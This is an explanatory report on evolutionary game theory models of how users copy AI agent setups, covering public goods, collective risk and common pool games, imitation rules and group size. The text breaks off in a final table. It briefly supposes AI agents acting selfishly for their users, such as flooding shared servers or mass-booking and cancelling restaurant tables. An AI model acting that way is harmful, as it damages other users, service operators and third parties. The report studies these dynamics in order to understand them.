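# Cultural evolution models of how users choose AI agents, and the risk of poor outcomes for society

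## Users, their agents and the dilemmas they share

Cultural evolution models of AI agents describe how people choose the AI systems that act for them. An agent here is an AI assistant that books, buys, fetches data or writes code for one person, its user. The user picks an AI model and gives it a general instruction, called an attitude, such as Collective (look after the common good) or Selfish (look after the user alone). The AI model and attitude together make up the user's setup. The theory assumes that setups spread by imitation, with users replacing their own setup with that of someone who is doing well. Researchers want to know how this copying affects everyone's welfare. A setup that gets better results for its user by harming other people can spread through the population until everyone is harmed.

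A shared online service is a simple case. Suppose several hundred assistants share a server that can answer only a limited number of requests a minute. An assistant that checks for news every few seconds serves its user slightly better than one that checks every hour. If only a few check that often, they do no visible harm. But when most do, the server slows down or fails, and all users lose the service, including those whose assistants checked less often.

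SourceHut, a site where programmers store and publish code, has faced something close to this. SourceHut (2025) reported disruption from aggressive crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, here to train language models, in a notice that ran from 17 to 24 March 2025. The notice records 168.5 hours of "downtime", but this does not mean SourceHut was offline for a week, because its countermeasures affected only the website, and code transfers and automated access were supposed to work as normal. In a personal post, *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, Drew DeVault (2025), who works on SourceHut, reported dozens of brief outages a week and months in which fending off crawlers took between 20 and 100% of each working week. On 6 June 2026 SourceHut (2026) announced that crawlers had got past its usual defences, and it switched off many of the site's pages to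 keep the rest running.

The March 2025 notice also gives a fair idea of what cooperation would look like. SourceHut asked the operators of well-meaning automated programs to let the server notify them of changes instead of checking it repeatedly, and to fetch only what was new in a project instead of downloading a fresh copy at every run. Each change takes an operator a little programming effort and benefits everyone who uses the site.

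Crawlers are an imperfect example, since they gather data for whoever trains the language model rather than doing tasks for individual users. Software that people have an AI write for them is a closer one. In August 2026, SourceHut (2026) said such projects use unusually large amounts of resources because they set up elaborate automated tests, produce larger bodies of code and submit changes often, which can lead to outages. SourceHut then barred new AI-assisted work from the site, though it gave politics and ethics as its main reasons. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe* that agents now start 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on GitHub, a far larger code host.

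GitHub has also had capacity trouble. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* linked the site's rapid growth to AI-powered development, and reported that the company had raised its target from ten to thirty times its existing capacity. On 17 August 2026 traffic reached a new peak, one component failed to keep up, and the site had an outage of 7 hours and 47 minutes. According to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, monthly commits (saved changes to code) had roughly doubled since April, from 1.4 to 2.9 billion. During the recovery, programs that received errors added to the load by resending their requests. GitHub blamed its own failure to expand in time and did not mention AI agents as a cause. These cases show that agents working for users can strain a service that others need, but they don't show whether the heavy users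 gained by it or whether anyone copied them.

### What makes a dilemma

In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting, that is, by taking the option that serves itself at the others' expense, although all would do better if all of them, or enough of them, cooperated. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines social dilemmas as situations in which selfish incentives diverge from the collective good, and it lists web services and communication networks among the common resources that companies may soon let AI agents use or manage. The crowded server would be only an engineering problem, not a social dilemma, if frequent requests slowed down only the assistant that sent them, or if users lost nothing by sending fewer.

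In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) imagine an assistant asked to book a restaurant table. It reserves many tables and cancels most of them at the last minute. This lets its user choose freely where to eat but harms restaurants and other diners.

### What evolves, and what it means to discard an agent

In this literature, culture means any information that people pass on socially and that can affect behaviour. Vallinder and Hughes take the conditions under which culture evolves from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who set them out in 1970. Members of the population must differ (variation), traits must be able to pass from one member to another (transmission), and some traits must spread more readily than others (selection). Users of AI agents plausibly meet all three conditions. They run different AI models under different instructions, they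 can copy each other's choices, and they tend to favour agents that do the job better.

The analogy with genetics has limits. A child inherits genes from its parents, whereas a user can copy a setup from anyone, may think about it first, and may change it a good deal. The models still apply because they need only a rule for who copies whom and an occasional random change to represent users who try something new.

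To adopt an agent is to take over another user's setup, and to discard one is to stop using it. This changes how many people the AI model acts for, and under which instruction, but need not change the model itself. Vallinder and Hughes offer two readings of the moment when new agents replace old ones. In the first, users notice that they are doing less well than their peers and switch. In the second, the companies that provide agents replace the AI models or prompts behind those that underperform. A single user has almost no influence on how the whole population fares and little reason to consider it. A provider whose agents act for every party in the game might have some reason to, because the harm its agents do falls on its own customers. The models in this report mostly follow the first reading. Both readings are idealised, as Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge, since real users and companies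 do not all switch on the same day.

### Three games

Experiments from 2026 with strategies written by language models use three games to represent the many dilemmas that agents might face. In each game, n agents play together for a fixed number of rounds. In every round, they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, and n_c is the number that cooperate.

In the public goods game, each agent starts with one unit. Cooperators contribute theirs to a common fund, which is multiplied by k and shared equally among all n agents, including those that contributed nothing. If n_c agents cooperate, each agent receives k·n_c/n, and defectors also keep their original unit. The multiplier k lies between 1 and n, so each contribution increases the group's total payoff, but the contributor's own share of it, the marginal return k/n, is less than the unit contributed. With four agents and k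 = 2, each gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if none does. If three contribute, they get 1.5 each and the defector gets 2.5. Whatever the others do, an agent that switches to defection gains half a unit and reduces the payoff of each of the other three by half a unit.

In the collective risk dilemma, everyone receives k if the number of cooperators reaches a threshold m, and nobody receives it otherwise. As before, a defector gets 1 more than a cooperator in either case. Of the three dilemmas, this is the closest to the overloaded server, which stays up for everyone if enough assistants hold back. With four agents, k = 2 and m = 2, two cooperators get 2 each and the two defectors get 3 each. If only one agent cooperates, it gets 0 and the others get 1 each. Defection is not always the better choice here, because if exactly one other agent cooperates, an agent raises its own payoff from 1 to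 2 by cooperating too. But each agent does best when it defects and enough others cooperate to meet the threshold.

The payoffs for four agents in a single round, with k = 2 in both games and m = 2 in the second, are as follows.

| Cooperators | Public goods: cooperator / defector | Total | Collective risk: cooperator / defector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 1 | 4 | – / 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 5 | 0 / 1 | 3 |
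| 2 | 1 / 2 | 6 | 2 / 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.5 / 2.5 | 7 | 2 / 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 / – | 8 | 2 / – | 8 |

In every row that contains both kinds of agent, the defector earns exactly 1 more than the cooperator. A user choosing whom to copy compares people within the same row, so they see this advantage but not the fall in the total from one row to another.

In the third game, the common pool resource, the harvest in one round affects the stock available in the next. The agents harvest a stock S that starts at full capacity. A cooperator takes S/(2n) and a defector takes twice that, S/n. The remaining stock, R, then regrows to R + 2R(1 − R/capacity) for the next round. Growth is slow when little remains and greatest when half the capacity remains.

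Suppose the capacity is 100 units and n = 4. If all four cooperate, each takes 12.5, and the remaining 50 units grow by 50, so the next round starts at 100. If two cooperate and two defect, they take 75 in total, and the remaining 25 units grow by 37.5, so the next round starts at 62.5. If all four defect, each takes 25 and nothing is left to regrow. This model fits a fishery better than a server, which recovers as soon as the load drops. For AI agents, a closer match may be the patience of volunteers who maintain free software. SourceHut noted in its August announcement that many of them complain of exhaustion from a flood of low-quality AI-generated contributions.

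Over more rounds, the same arithmetic shows that a user can do better than others but worse than under full cooperation. Suppose one of the four agents defects in every round and the others always cooperate. The stock falls towards 44.4 units but does not collapse. The defector then takes about 11 units a round, less than the 12.5 it would get if all four cooperated. Each cooperator takes about 5.6, so the defector's user still does twice as well as the others. With two constant defectors, the stock dwindles to nothing. In general, it survives only if fewer than a third of the agents defect in every round.

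### Scoring the outcome for everyone

Researchers compare results across games using welfare efficiency. They take the total payoff of all agents, subtract the lowest total the game allows, and divide by the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals. The worst possible outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1.

In the public goods game, each additional cooperator adds k − 1 to the total, so welfare efficiency is the share of agents that cooperate, and universal defection scores 0. In the collective risk dilemma, the total is instead lowest when m − 1 agents contribute, because the threshold fails and their contributions are wasted, and highest when exactly m contribute. With four agents, k = 2 and m = 2, the lowest total is 3 and the highest is 10. Universal defection gives a total of 4, which scores (4 − 3)/(10 − 3), or 1/7, about 14%. With 64 agents and m = 32, the lowest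 total is 33 and the highest is 160. Universal defection gives a total of 64, which scores 31/127, about 24%.

In this game, a higher score in a larger group does not necessarily mean that anyone is better off. Universal defection scores 14% with four agents and 24% with 64, although every agent earns exactly 1 in both cases. A group can also score below universal defection. If only six of the 64 agents contribute, the group misses the threshold, six units are wasted, and the score is about 20%. Even full cooperation scores only 71% with four agents and 75% with 64, because every contribution beyond the threshold is also wasted.

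In the common pool resource game, universal defection scores 0 whenever there are two or more rounds, because stripping the stock at once gives the lowest total. Stock left after the last round has no value, so to reach the highest total, which scores 1, agents must cooperate until the final round and then all defect. Agents that cooperate throughout score slightly less than 1, or about 0.95 over 20 rounds.

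### Group size and the number of users

Population size could mean either of two numbers. Group size, n, is the number of agents that play one game together. The user population, N, is the number of users among whom setups spread by copying. On the crowded server, n is the number of assistants that send requests to the same machine, while N is the number of people who might hear that a setup works well and switch to it, including people whose assistants have never used that machine.

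The number of users and the size of the groups their agents play in can vary separately, and they have different effects. Suppose 1,024 users have agents that play the public goods game with k = 2. In groups of four, they play 256 separate games, and a contributor gets back half of each unit it contributes. In groups of 64, they play 16 games, and a contributor gets back about 3% of each unit. If half the users have cooperative agents and groups form at random, about one in 16 groups of four will consist only of cooperators, while an all-cooperator group of 64 will practically never form. Doubling the number of users to 2,048 doesn't change the return on a contribution and barely changes the odds of an all-cooperator group. It mainly reduces the effect of chance on which setup takes over.

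The distinction between group size and population size is easy to miss in the literature. The abstract of the February 2026 experiment on many-player games refers to "population sizes", but the experiment varied group size, with games of four and 64 agents.

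## How copying successful people changes a population: models from 1958 to 2007

The rule by which users copy each other affects which setup spreads, how quickly, and how much of the result is luck. The researchers who run experiments with language models took their rules from evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in biology in the 1970s. In their review of the field, *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2008) interpret its models both biologically, with successful types having more offspring, and culturally, with people copying whoever is doing well without analysing the game they are in.

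### Three copying rules

The Moran process dates from 1958 and began as a model of how genes spread. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, applied it to strategies written by language models. In the terms used here, it runs as follows:

1. Let every agent play, and record the payoff each user receives.
2. Pick one user to be copied, with a probability proportional to payoff.
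3. Pick another user with equal probability for everyone, and give that user a copy of the first one's setup.
4. Repeat until all users have the same setup.

Traulsen and Hauert compare step 2 to a roulette wheel on which users with higher payoffs get larger slots. If three users have payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, their slots take up a sixth, a third and a half of the wheel. Step 3 ignores payoffs, so a user who is doing well is as likely to give up their setup as one who is doing badly.

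Users can also all switch at the same time, each choosing whom to copy with probability proportional to payoff. Biologists call this the Wright-Fisher process. In the public goods game with groups of four and k = 2, if half the users have agents that always contribute and half have agents that never do, contributors earn 1.25 on average and the others earn 1.75. The expected share of contributors then falls from 50% to about 42% after one round of copying and 33% after two.

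These two rules depend on payoff ratios, so adding the same amount to every payoff changes the result. If every user received 10 extra units, the differences between their payoffs would stay the same, but the contributors' share would fall only to 49% in the first round. The wheel also doesn't work with negative payoffs. Modellers therefore often mix payoffs with a fixed baseline, and the result depends on how much weight they give to each.

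Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, used a rule that depends only on payoff differences. They borrowed its formula, the Fermi function, from statistical physics, and published a second paper on the rule in 2007. In its simplest form:

1. Pick a random user i, who reconsiders, and another random user j, who serves as the model.
2. Calculate p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(π_j − π_i))), where π_i and π_j are the payoffs of the two users.
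3. User i copies j's setup with probability p and otherwise changes nothing.

In earlier versions, either user could copy the other. According to *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008), this doubles the speed of change.

Selection strength, β, sets how strongly users respond to a payoff difference. The table gives the chance that a user copies someone with a higher payoff, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1.

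| Payoff gap | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 50.6% | 52.5% | 59.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.1% | 62.2% | 88.1% |
| 1 (the largest possible) | 56.2% | 73.1% | 98.2% |

With β = 1, users copy someone who is doing better only 73% of the time when the payoff gap is 1, the largest possible, and 52.5% of the time when it is 0.1. They also copy people who are doing worse, 27% of the time when the gap is 1 and 47.5% when it is 0.1. These users may be misjudging who is doing well, or switching for reasons unrelated to payoff. At β = 0, payoffs have no effect. At very high β, users always copy the better performer, however small the difference.

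The effect of β depends on the scale of the payoffs, because multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, which models emotions and cooperation, uses β = 1 and cites earlier models and behavioural experiments with people to support this value. Those sources support using β = 1 in another model only if the payoffs are on a comparable scale. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also use β = 1 in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, and repeat their simulations with the other two values in the table.

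### Why a small bias decides the outcome

Suppose 100 users are evenly split between setups A and B, and A always earns 0.1 more. A user of B who looks at a user of A switches with probability 52.5%, while a user of A who looks at a user of B switches with probability 47.5%. In one round of 100 comparisons, each user reconsiders once on average, and about 25 comparisons are of each kind. On average, about 13.1 users switch to A and 11.9 switch to B, so A gains little more than one user. Chance typically moves the numbers by about five users in either direction, so it affects a single round far more than the difference in payoffs does.

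But the effect of the bias adds up from round to round, while good and bad luck partly cancel. After about 16 rounds, the bias has moved about 20 users towards A, roughly as many as chance typically moves in that time. After that, the bias has the larger effect. With 10,000 users, chance typically moves the share by only half a percentage point a round, while the bias moves it by 1.25 points. In a population that large, a setup that starts with 10% of users and earns 0.1 more than its rival will have about 23% after 20 rounds, 57% after 50 and 94% after 100.

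This curve can be derived from the copying rule. Let x be the share of users with setup A. The probability that a user of B looks at a user of A is x(1 − x), and so is the probability of the reverse. The first kind of meeting adds a user to A with probability p, and the second removes one with probability 1 − p. Over one round, the expected change in x is therefore

x(1 − x)(2p − 1).

Under the Fermi rule, 2p − 1 equals tanh(β(π_A − π_B)/2). The function tanh is close to its argument when the argument is small, so

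dx/dt ≈ (β/2) · x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B).

The average payoff in the population is π̄ = xπ_A + (1 − x)π_B, which means that (1 − x)(π_A − π_B) is the same as π_A − π̄. Substituting this gives

dx/dt ≈ (β/2) · x(π_A − π̄).

This is the replicator equation, apart from the factor β/2, which only sets the speed of change. A setup gains share if it earns more than the current average and loses share if it earns less. Traulsen and colleagues show that the random part of the change is proportional to √(x(1 − x)/N), so it shrinks toward zero as the number of users grows.

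The match is exact only in the limit of weak selection, as *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) also notes. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the simpler equation overstates the speed of change by at most 8% when β = 1, but can overstate it by a factor of two when β = 4. When there are only two setups, both equations give the same direction of change. With more setups, the strength of selection can affect which one wins. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that some payoff tables rank strategies differently under strong selection than under weak selection. Results at a single value of β are therefore worth checking at others.

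The average payoff can fall under the replicator equation. In the public goods game above, agents that always contribute get a payoff half a unit lower than agents that never do, whatever the mix. At each step, users on balance move to the setup with the higher payoff, so the contributors' share x keeps falling. The average payoff is 1 + x, so it falls too, from 2 when everyone contributes towards 1 when nobody does.

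In other games, the payoff gap may change sign as the mix changes. If each setup does better when it is rare, copying leads to a stable mix of the two. If each does better when it is common, whichever starts above a certain share takes over. Researchers still use the finite and infinite versions side by side. For example, *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies both to users who decide how closely to monitor an AI system and developers who decide how safe to make it.

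### Fixation, drift and mutation

In a finite population, copying alone eventually leaves everyone with the same setup. This is called fixation. If payoffs have no effect, a setup that starts with i of the N users reaches fixation with probability i/N. If it always earns a fixed amount g more than its rival, the Fermi rule gives

(1 − exp(−βgi)) / (1 − exp(−βgN)).

With β = 1, g = 0.1 and 100 users, a better setup that only one user has tried has a 9.5% chance of taking over. A setup that earns the same as the existing one has a 1% chance, so the advantage helps, but the better setup still dies out about nine times in ten. A setup that earns 0.1 less has about one chance in 210,000. If the users start evenly split, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + exp(−βgN/2)), which is the Fermi function with the gap multiplied by half the number of users. The better setup then takes over 73% of the time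 among 20 users and 99.3% of the time among 100.

In one example, Traulsen and colleagues model a population of 20 that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which defecting always gives the higher payoff. They add up each player's payoffs over all encounters, and a defector's total is always 21 points higher than a cooperator's. With β = 0.01, a defector who compares itself with a cooperator still copies the cooperator 45% of the time. Yet by their formula, cooperators who start as half the population have only an 11% chance of taking over, and with β = 0.1 that chance falls below one in a billion.

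Random change in the shares of setups is called drift. Drift alone can cause fixation, so a single run in which one setup takes over is weak evidence that payoffs favoured it. Willis, Du and colleagues illustrate the Moran process with a run that began with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players and ended after 29 steps with only aggressive ones. Because eight of the twelve players started out aggressive, that attitude would take over in two-thirds of such runs on average even if payoffs made no difference.

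When payoffs favour a stable mix, fixation is still certain eventually, but the expected time to reach it grows exponentially with the number of users. So for any large population, the mix is the more useful prediction.

In these models, mutation means an occasional random change of setup. It can bring back any setup that has died out, which copying alone cannot do, and the population settles around an equilibrium where copying and mutation balance. If two setups again have a gap of 0.1, with β = 1, and 1% of users pick one of the two at random each round, the better setup levels off at about 91% of a large population. If 5% of users do so, it levels off at about 71%, although its advantage is the same. In a finite population, drift keeps pushing the shares away from these values, and copying and mutation pull them back. The final generation of one run may therefore be unusual, so researchers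 need to average over many generations or runs to estimate the equilibrium.

Final shares also need a benchmark, which is the average share expected if payoffs did not matter. If all setups started with equal shares and were equally likely to arise by mutation, the benchmark would be the same for each, or about 17% with six setups. If three of the six were Collective and three Selfish, the benchmark for each attitude would be 50%. A setup with 30% of users would then be above its benchmark, while a Collective attitude with 40% would be below its own. If four of the six setups were Selfish, the benchmark for the Selfish attitude would be 67%.

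### Copying and reasoning about the best reply

A user could also ignore others' results and figure out which setup would work best given what everyone else is doing. Game theorists call this a best reply. It requires knowledge of the game, which users of AI agents will often lack, but unlike copying, it can lead to a setup that nobody has tried yet.

Copying can still be a sensible way to choose. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996, journal version 1998), Schlag considered people who choose repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs. They remember only the latest round and see one other person's choice and payoff. Schlag looked for rules that never lower expected payoffs, whatever the options are worth. The best of these rules is to change only by copying, never to copy someone who did worse, and to copy someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in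 their payoffs. In a large population where everyone follows this rule, the share of people choosing each option approximately follows the replicator equation.

The more obvious rule, always to copy whoever did better, can fail because users mistake luck for quality. Suppose one setup always earns 0.3, and another earns 1 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise. The risky setup earns more on average, at 0.4. But it does worse in 60% of comparisons, so users who always copy the better performer will drift towards the safe one. Under Schlag's rule, a user of the safe setup who looks at a risky one switches with a probability of 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. A user of the risky setup who looks at a safe one switches with a probability of only 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, so the population moves towards the risky setup.

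The Fermi rule with β = 1 also moves the population in the right direction, with probabilities of 52% and 48%. A weak response to payoffs is reasonable here because a payoff observed once is partly luck. Unlike Schlag's rule, the Fermi rule has users sometimes copy people who did worse.

Schlag's guarantee applies when the value of each option does not depend on how many people choose it, which is not the case in a social dilemma. In the public goods game, users who follow Schlag's rule will, on average, gradually move towards universal defection.

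In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Vega-Redondo (1997) analysed copying in a market where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. As Schipper describes the model, firms copy the output of whichever firm was most successful in the previous round, though they don't all adjust at once and sometimes make mistakes. In the long run, the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit.

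An example with two firms shows why. Suppose the price is 13 minus total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. If each firm produces 4 units, neither can gain by changing its output alone. Then one firm produces 5 by mistake and the other copies it, and later the same happens with 6.

| Output of the two firms | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 5 | 16 and 16 |
| 5 and 4 | 4 | 15 and 12 |
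| 5 and 5 | 3 | 10 and 10 |
| 6 and 5 | 2 | 6 and 5 |
| 6 and 6 | 1 | 0 and 0 |

The first mistake lowers the profit of the firm that makes it by 1 and its rival's profit by 4. The rival now earns less than the firm that made the mistake, so it copies the mistake. When both firms make 6 units, a firm that worked out its best reply would cut its output to 3 and earn 9. Its rival would then earn 18, so a firm that copies the higher earner would go back to 6. Production stops rising at 6 units each because a firm that made 7 would lose more than its rival.

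The firms end up with no profit, though their customers benefit from the lower price. The result also depends on which other firms they can observe. If a firm earning 10 saw a similar market where each of the two firms produces 4 and earns 16, it would copy their lower output.

Schipper (2004), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to a wider class of games, including common pool resource games. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, found a weakness in the theory. If firms' costs differ even slightly, any outcome in which all firms produce the same amount will occur some of the time in the long run. But when they tested this in experiments, the price-equals-cost outcome still predicted behaviour well.

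In the public goods game, copying and best replies both lead to defection, since a single round gives no reason to contribute. In the collective risk dilemma, they can lead to different outcomes. The earlier example has four agents, with exactly the two cooperators that the threshold requires. A cooperator's user who works out the best reply will change nothing, since defecting would cut the payoff from 2 to 1. A user who only compares payoffs sees that defectors earn 3, and may copy one. If so, the group misses the threshold and all four users are worse off.

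## Why large groups and small benefits favour defection: theory and human experiments before language models

When agents copy higher earners, contributions to the public goods game decline at any group size. The speed of the decline depends on the defector's advantage, which grows with the number of agents in a game and shrinks as the benefit k rises. Group size matters even more if agents can react to what others did in earlier rounds, because it affects how many cooperators a group needs before cooperation pays.

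### Agents that always do the same thing

Take a very large user population in which a share x of users have agents that always contribute, and the rest have agents that always defect. Groups form at random, so each of an agent's n − 1 partners contributes with probability x, whatever the agent itself does. A contributor can expect k(1 + (n − 1)x)/n a round, and a defector 1 + k(n − 1)x/n. The defector's advantage is therefore

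1 − k/n,

whatever the mix of users. With k = 2, this is 0.5 in groups of four and 0.97 in groups of 64. Raising k to 3 halves it to 0.25 in the small groups but only lowers it to 0.95 in the large ones.

Contributors are on average in slightly better groups, if only because each one adds to its own group. Defectors' advantage across the whole population is therefore smaller than their advantage within a group, which is a full unit. This is a very weak form of group selection. *The cancellation effect at the group level* defines a group selection model as one in which defectors do better than cooperators within groups, but groups with more cooperators do better than other groups.

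When groups form at random, the share of contributors is on average 1/n higher in a contributor's group than in a defector's. A group's average payoff rises by k − 1 as that share goes from 0 to 1, so contributors gain (k − 1)/n from being in better groups. Relative to the average of their own groups, they do worse than defectors by (n − 1)/n. With k = 2, the gain is 0.25 and the loss 0.75 in groups of four, compared with 0.016 and 0.98 in groups of 64. The gain exceeds the loss only if k is greater than n, in which case there is no dilemma, so random grouping alone cannot sustain cooperation.

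Contributors can earn more than defectors if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. Suppose each partner has the same setup as the agent with probability F, and is otherwise a random user. Contributors then earn more if F exceeds (n − k)/(k(n − 1)). With k = 2, this threshold is 33% in groups of four and 49% in groups of 64. With k = 3, the thresholds are 11% and 32%.

### Conditional cooperators

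An agent that plays many rounds can stop contributing when others don't contribute. The strictest conditional cooperator contributes in the first round, and after that only if all its partners contributed in the previous round. Suppose a share x of users have such agents, and the rest have agents that always defect.

In the first round, the conditional cooperator loses 1 − k/n compared with a defector, as before. What happens next depends on its partners. With probability x^(n−1), they are all conditional cooperators too, and each member of the group earns k in every remaining round. Otherwise at least one partner defects, everyone else stops contributing, and all earn 1. A defector always earns 1 after the first round. Over r rounds, conditional cooperators therefore do better if

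(r − 1)(k − 1)x^(n−1) > 1 − k/n.

This sets a threshold for x. Copying spreads conditional cooperation when x is above the threshold and defection when x is below it. The table gives the threshold for 20 rounds.

| Group size | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = n/2 (marginal return 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 19% | 30% |
| 8 | 63% | 56% | 51% |
| 16 | 81% | 77% | 69% |
| 64 | 95% | 94% | 89% |
| 256 | 99% | 99% | 97% |

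If half the users start with conditional cooperators and k = 2, cooperation takes over in groups of four, but defection takes over in groups of eight or more. Even when 90% of users have conditional cooperators, a conditional cooperator in a group of 64 has only about a 1 in 760 chance that all its partners are conditional cooperators too.

Better payoffs and longer games do little to lower the threshold in large groups. Raising k from 2 to 3 lowers it by about 11 percentage points when n = 4, but by only one when n = 64. With k = 2, playing 200 rounds instead of 20 lowers it from 30% to 14% when n = 4, and from 95% to 92% when n = 64.

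The last column separates two effects of increasing n while k stays the same. The marginal return k/n falls, so contributors lose more on each contribution, and the group needs more cooperators to work. If k rises with n to keep the marginal return at 0.5, the threshold still rises from 30% to 89%. For strict conditional cooperators, then, most of the harm comes from the number of partners who must all cooperate.

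### Leniency, last rounds and mistakes

The derivation leaves out strategies that put up with some defection. Suppose an agent keeps contributing as long as at least θ of its partners did so in the previous round. Its own choice then matters most when exactly θ of its partners are conditional cooperators, because without it the others would stop. If more than θ are, cooperation continues anyway and a defector in its place would earn more. Writing P(θ) and P(>θ) for the probabilities of these two cases, lenient cooperators do better than defectors if

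(r − 1)[P(θ)(k(θ + 1)/n − 1) − P(>θ)(1 − k/n)] > 1 − k/n.

With n = 4, k = 2, 20 rounds and θ = 2, so that the agent tolerates one defector, this holds when between 15% and 72% of users have lenient cooperators. Lenient cooperators need half as many users as strict ones to start spreading. But once they are common, defectors do well among them, so copying leads to a stable mix in which 28% of users have defectors.

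In groups of 64, leniency hardly helps if k stays at 2. An agent that tolerates one defector does better than a defector only once 94% of users have it, compared with 95% for a strict conditional cooperator. An agent that tolerates six defectors never does better than a defector, whatever its share, and neither does one that requires only about half of its partners to contribute (θ = 32). With a marginal return of 0.5, this last agent does better than a defector once a third of users have it, and its share settles at about 60%. This is because a contributor breaks even when n/k agents contribute, itself included, which means 32 of the 64 agents with k = 2 but only two with a marginal return of 0.5. The fall in the marginal return therefore determines whether lenient conditional cooperators can do better than defectors, though it matters little for strict ones.

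A known last round also favours defection. An agent that behaves like a strict conditional cooperator but defects in the last round earns 1 − k/n more in a fully cooperative group and the same in any other. Once most users have this version, an agent that defects in the last two rounds does better still, and so on. In theory, cooperation can unravel back to the first round, provided that users try each variant and know when the game ends.

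Strict rules also work badly when agents make mistakes. If each agent defects by accident in 1% of rounds, the first accident happens after about 25 rounds on average in a group of four conditional cooperators, but after only about two in a group of 64.

### How rare cooperators get started

When conditional cooperators are rare (x near 0), almost all of their partners are defectors, so they lose by cooperating in the first round and get nothing in return. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed this problem in *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988), using strategies that keep cooperating if enough others do. They concluded that as groups grow, reciprocity can evolve only under extremely restrictive conditions. Their conclusion was about genetic evolution, but the arithmetic is the same for users who copy each other.

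A slight tendency for similar individuals to interact may be enough to start reciprocity between two players. Boyd et al. (2014) consider it unclear whether the low genetic similarity within human groups could also start conditional cooperation in larger groups. They also doubt the explanation for pairs, because many other vertebrates live in groups but very rarely reciprocate. They add that in humans, third parties often enforce reciprocity between two people through social norms.

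The way similar agents are grouped also matters, because one fully cooperative group produces far more benefit than several partly cooperative ones. Suppose a few users have strict conditional cooperators, with k = 2, n = 64 and 20 rounds. If each partner independently has a 5% chance of being of the same kind, a group will practically never cooperate beyond the first round. But if 5% of these agents' games are entirely among themselves, and they meet only defectors in the rest, they earn more than defectors, even though the average similarity between partners is still 5%. The break-even share of such games is 4.6%, or 2.4% in groups of four. A workplace could create this second pattern by giving all its staff the same setup on a server that only they used, but scattered enthusiasts could not.

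Groups that last can also favour cooperation. In Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak's *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006), individuals reproduce within their own group in proportion to their payoffs. A group that reaches its maximum size sometimes splits in two, and another group then dies out. Cooperators lose ground within each group, but groups with many of them grow and split faster. If selection is weak and splits are rare, selection favours cooperators when

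b/c > 1 + n/G,

where c is the cost to the cooperator, b is the total benefit to the other members, n is the maximum group size and G is the number of groups.

For a contributor in the public goods game, c is 1 − k/n and b is k(n − 1)/n. With k = 2, b/c is 3 in groups of four and about 2 in groups of 64. Cooperators therefore have an advantage if 1,024 individuals live in 256 groups of four, where b/c must exceed 1.02, but not if they live in 16 groups of 64, where it must exceed 5. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, migration between groups raises this threshold by the average number of migrants that leave a group before it splits, so even in groups of four, cooperators would keep their advantage only if that average were below about two.

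Users of AI agents need not belong to lasting groups. In the simulations described later in this report, Willis and colleagues draw every group at random from 512 users, and any user can copy any other. No group grows, splits or dies out, so Traulsen and Nowak's condition does not apply, although Willis and colleagues also speak of group selection. Any advantage from grouping must therefore come from chance differences in group composition. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) presents a model of many groups in which altruists can spread even when individuals mix a great deal. Rare altruists sometimes end up together by chance, and they then gain a lot because they achieve more together than the sum of what each would achieve alone. Strict conditional cooperators also benefit from such synergy, but agents that always contribute do not,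 because each contribution adds the same amount however many others contribute.

### When a group has to reach a threshold

In the collective risk dilemma, cooperating pays only when it makes the difference between failure and success, that is, when exactly m − 1 of an agent's partners cooperate. In a single round with random groups, cooperators do better than defectors if k times the probability of this is greater than 1:

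k · C(n − 1, m − 1) · x^(m−1) · (1 − x)^(n−m) > 1.

Here C(n − 1, m − 1) is the number of ways to choose m − 1 of the n − 1 partners. The formula comes from *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011), where the game looks slightly different. Each player starts with a sum of money and can give up a fraction c of it. If too few do so, there is a certain probability, the risk, that everyone loses what they have left. In that game, c divided by the risk corresponds to 1/k here.

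The probability of making the difference is highest when x is (m − 1)/(n − 1), but is still only 44% with n = 4 and m = 2, and 10% with n = 64 and m = 32. Cooperators can therefore do better than defectors at some mix of users only if k is greater than 2.25 in the small groups and about 10 in the large ones. With k = 2, defectors always do better in a single round, even in groups of four.

When k is large enough, cooperators do better than defectors within a range of x. Copying drives cooperators out if they start below this range, and otherwise leads to a stable mix at its upper end. Santos and Pacheco compared group sizes at a cost-to-risk ratio of 0.1, equivalent to k = 10. The table shows the results of applying their formula to a large population at k = 10.

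| Group size | Threshold m | Share of cooperators needed to start | Stable share | Groups that then succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4% | 80% | 97% |
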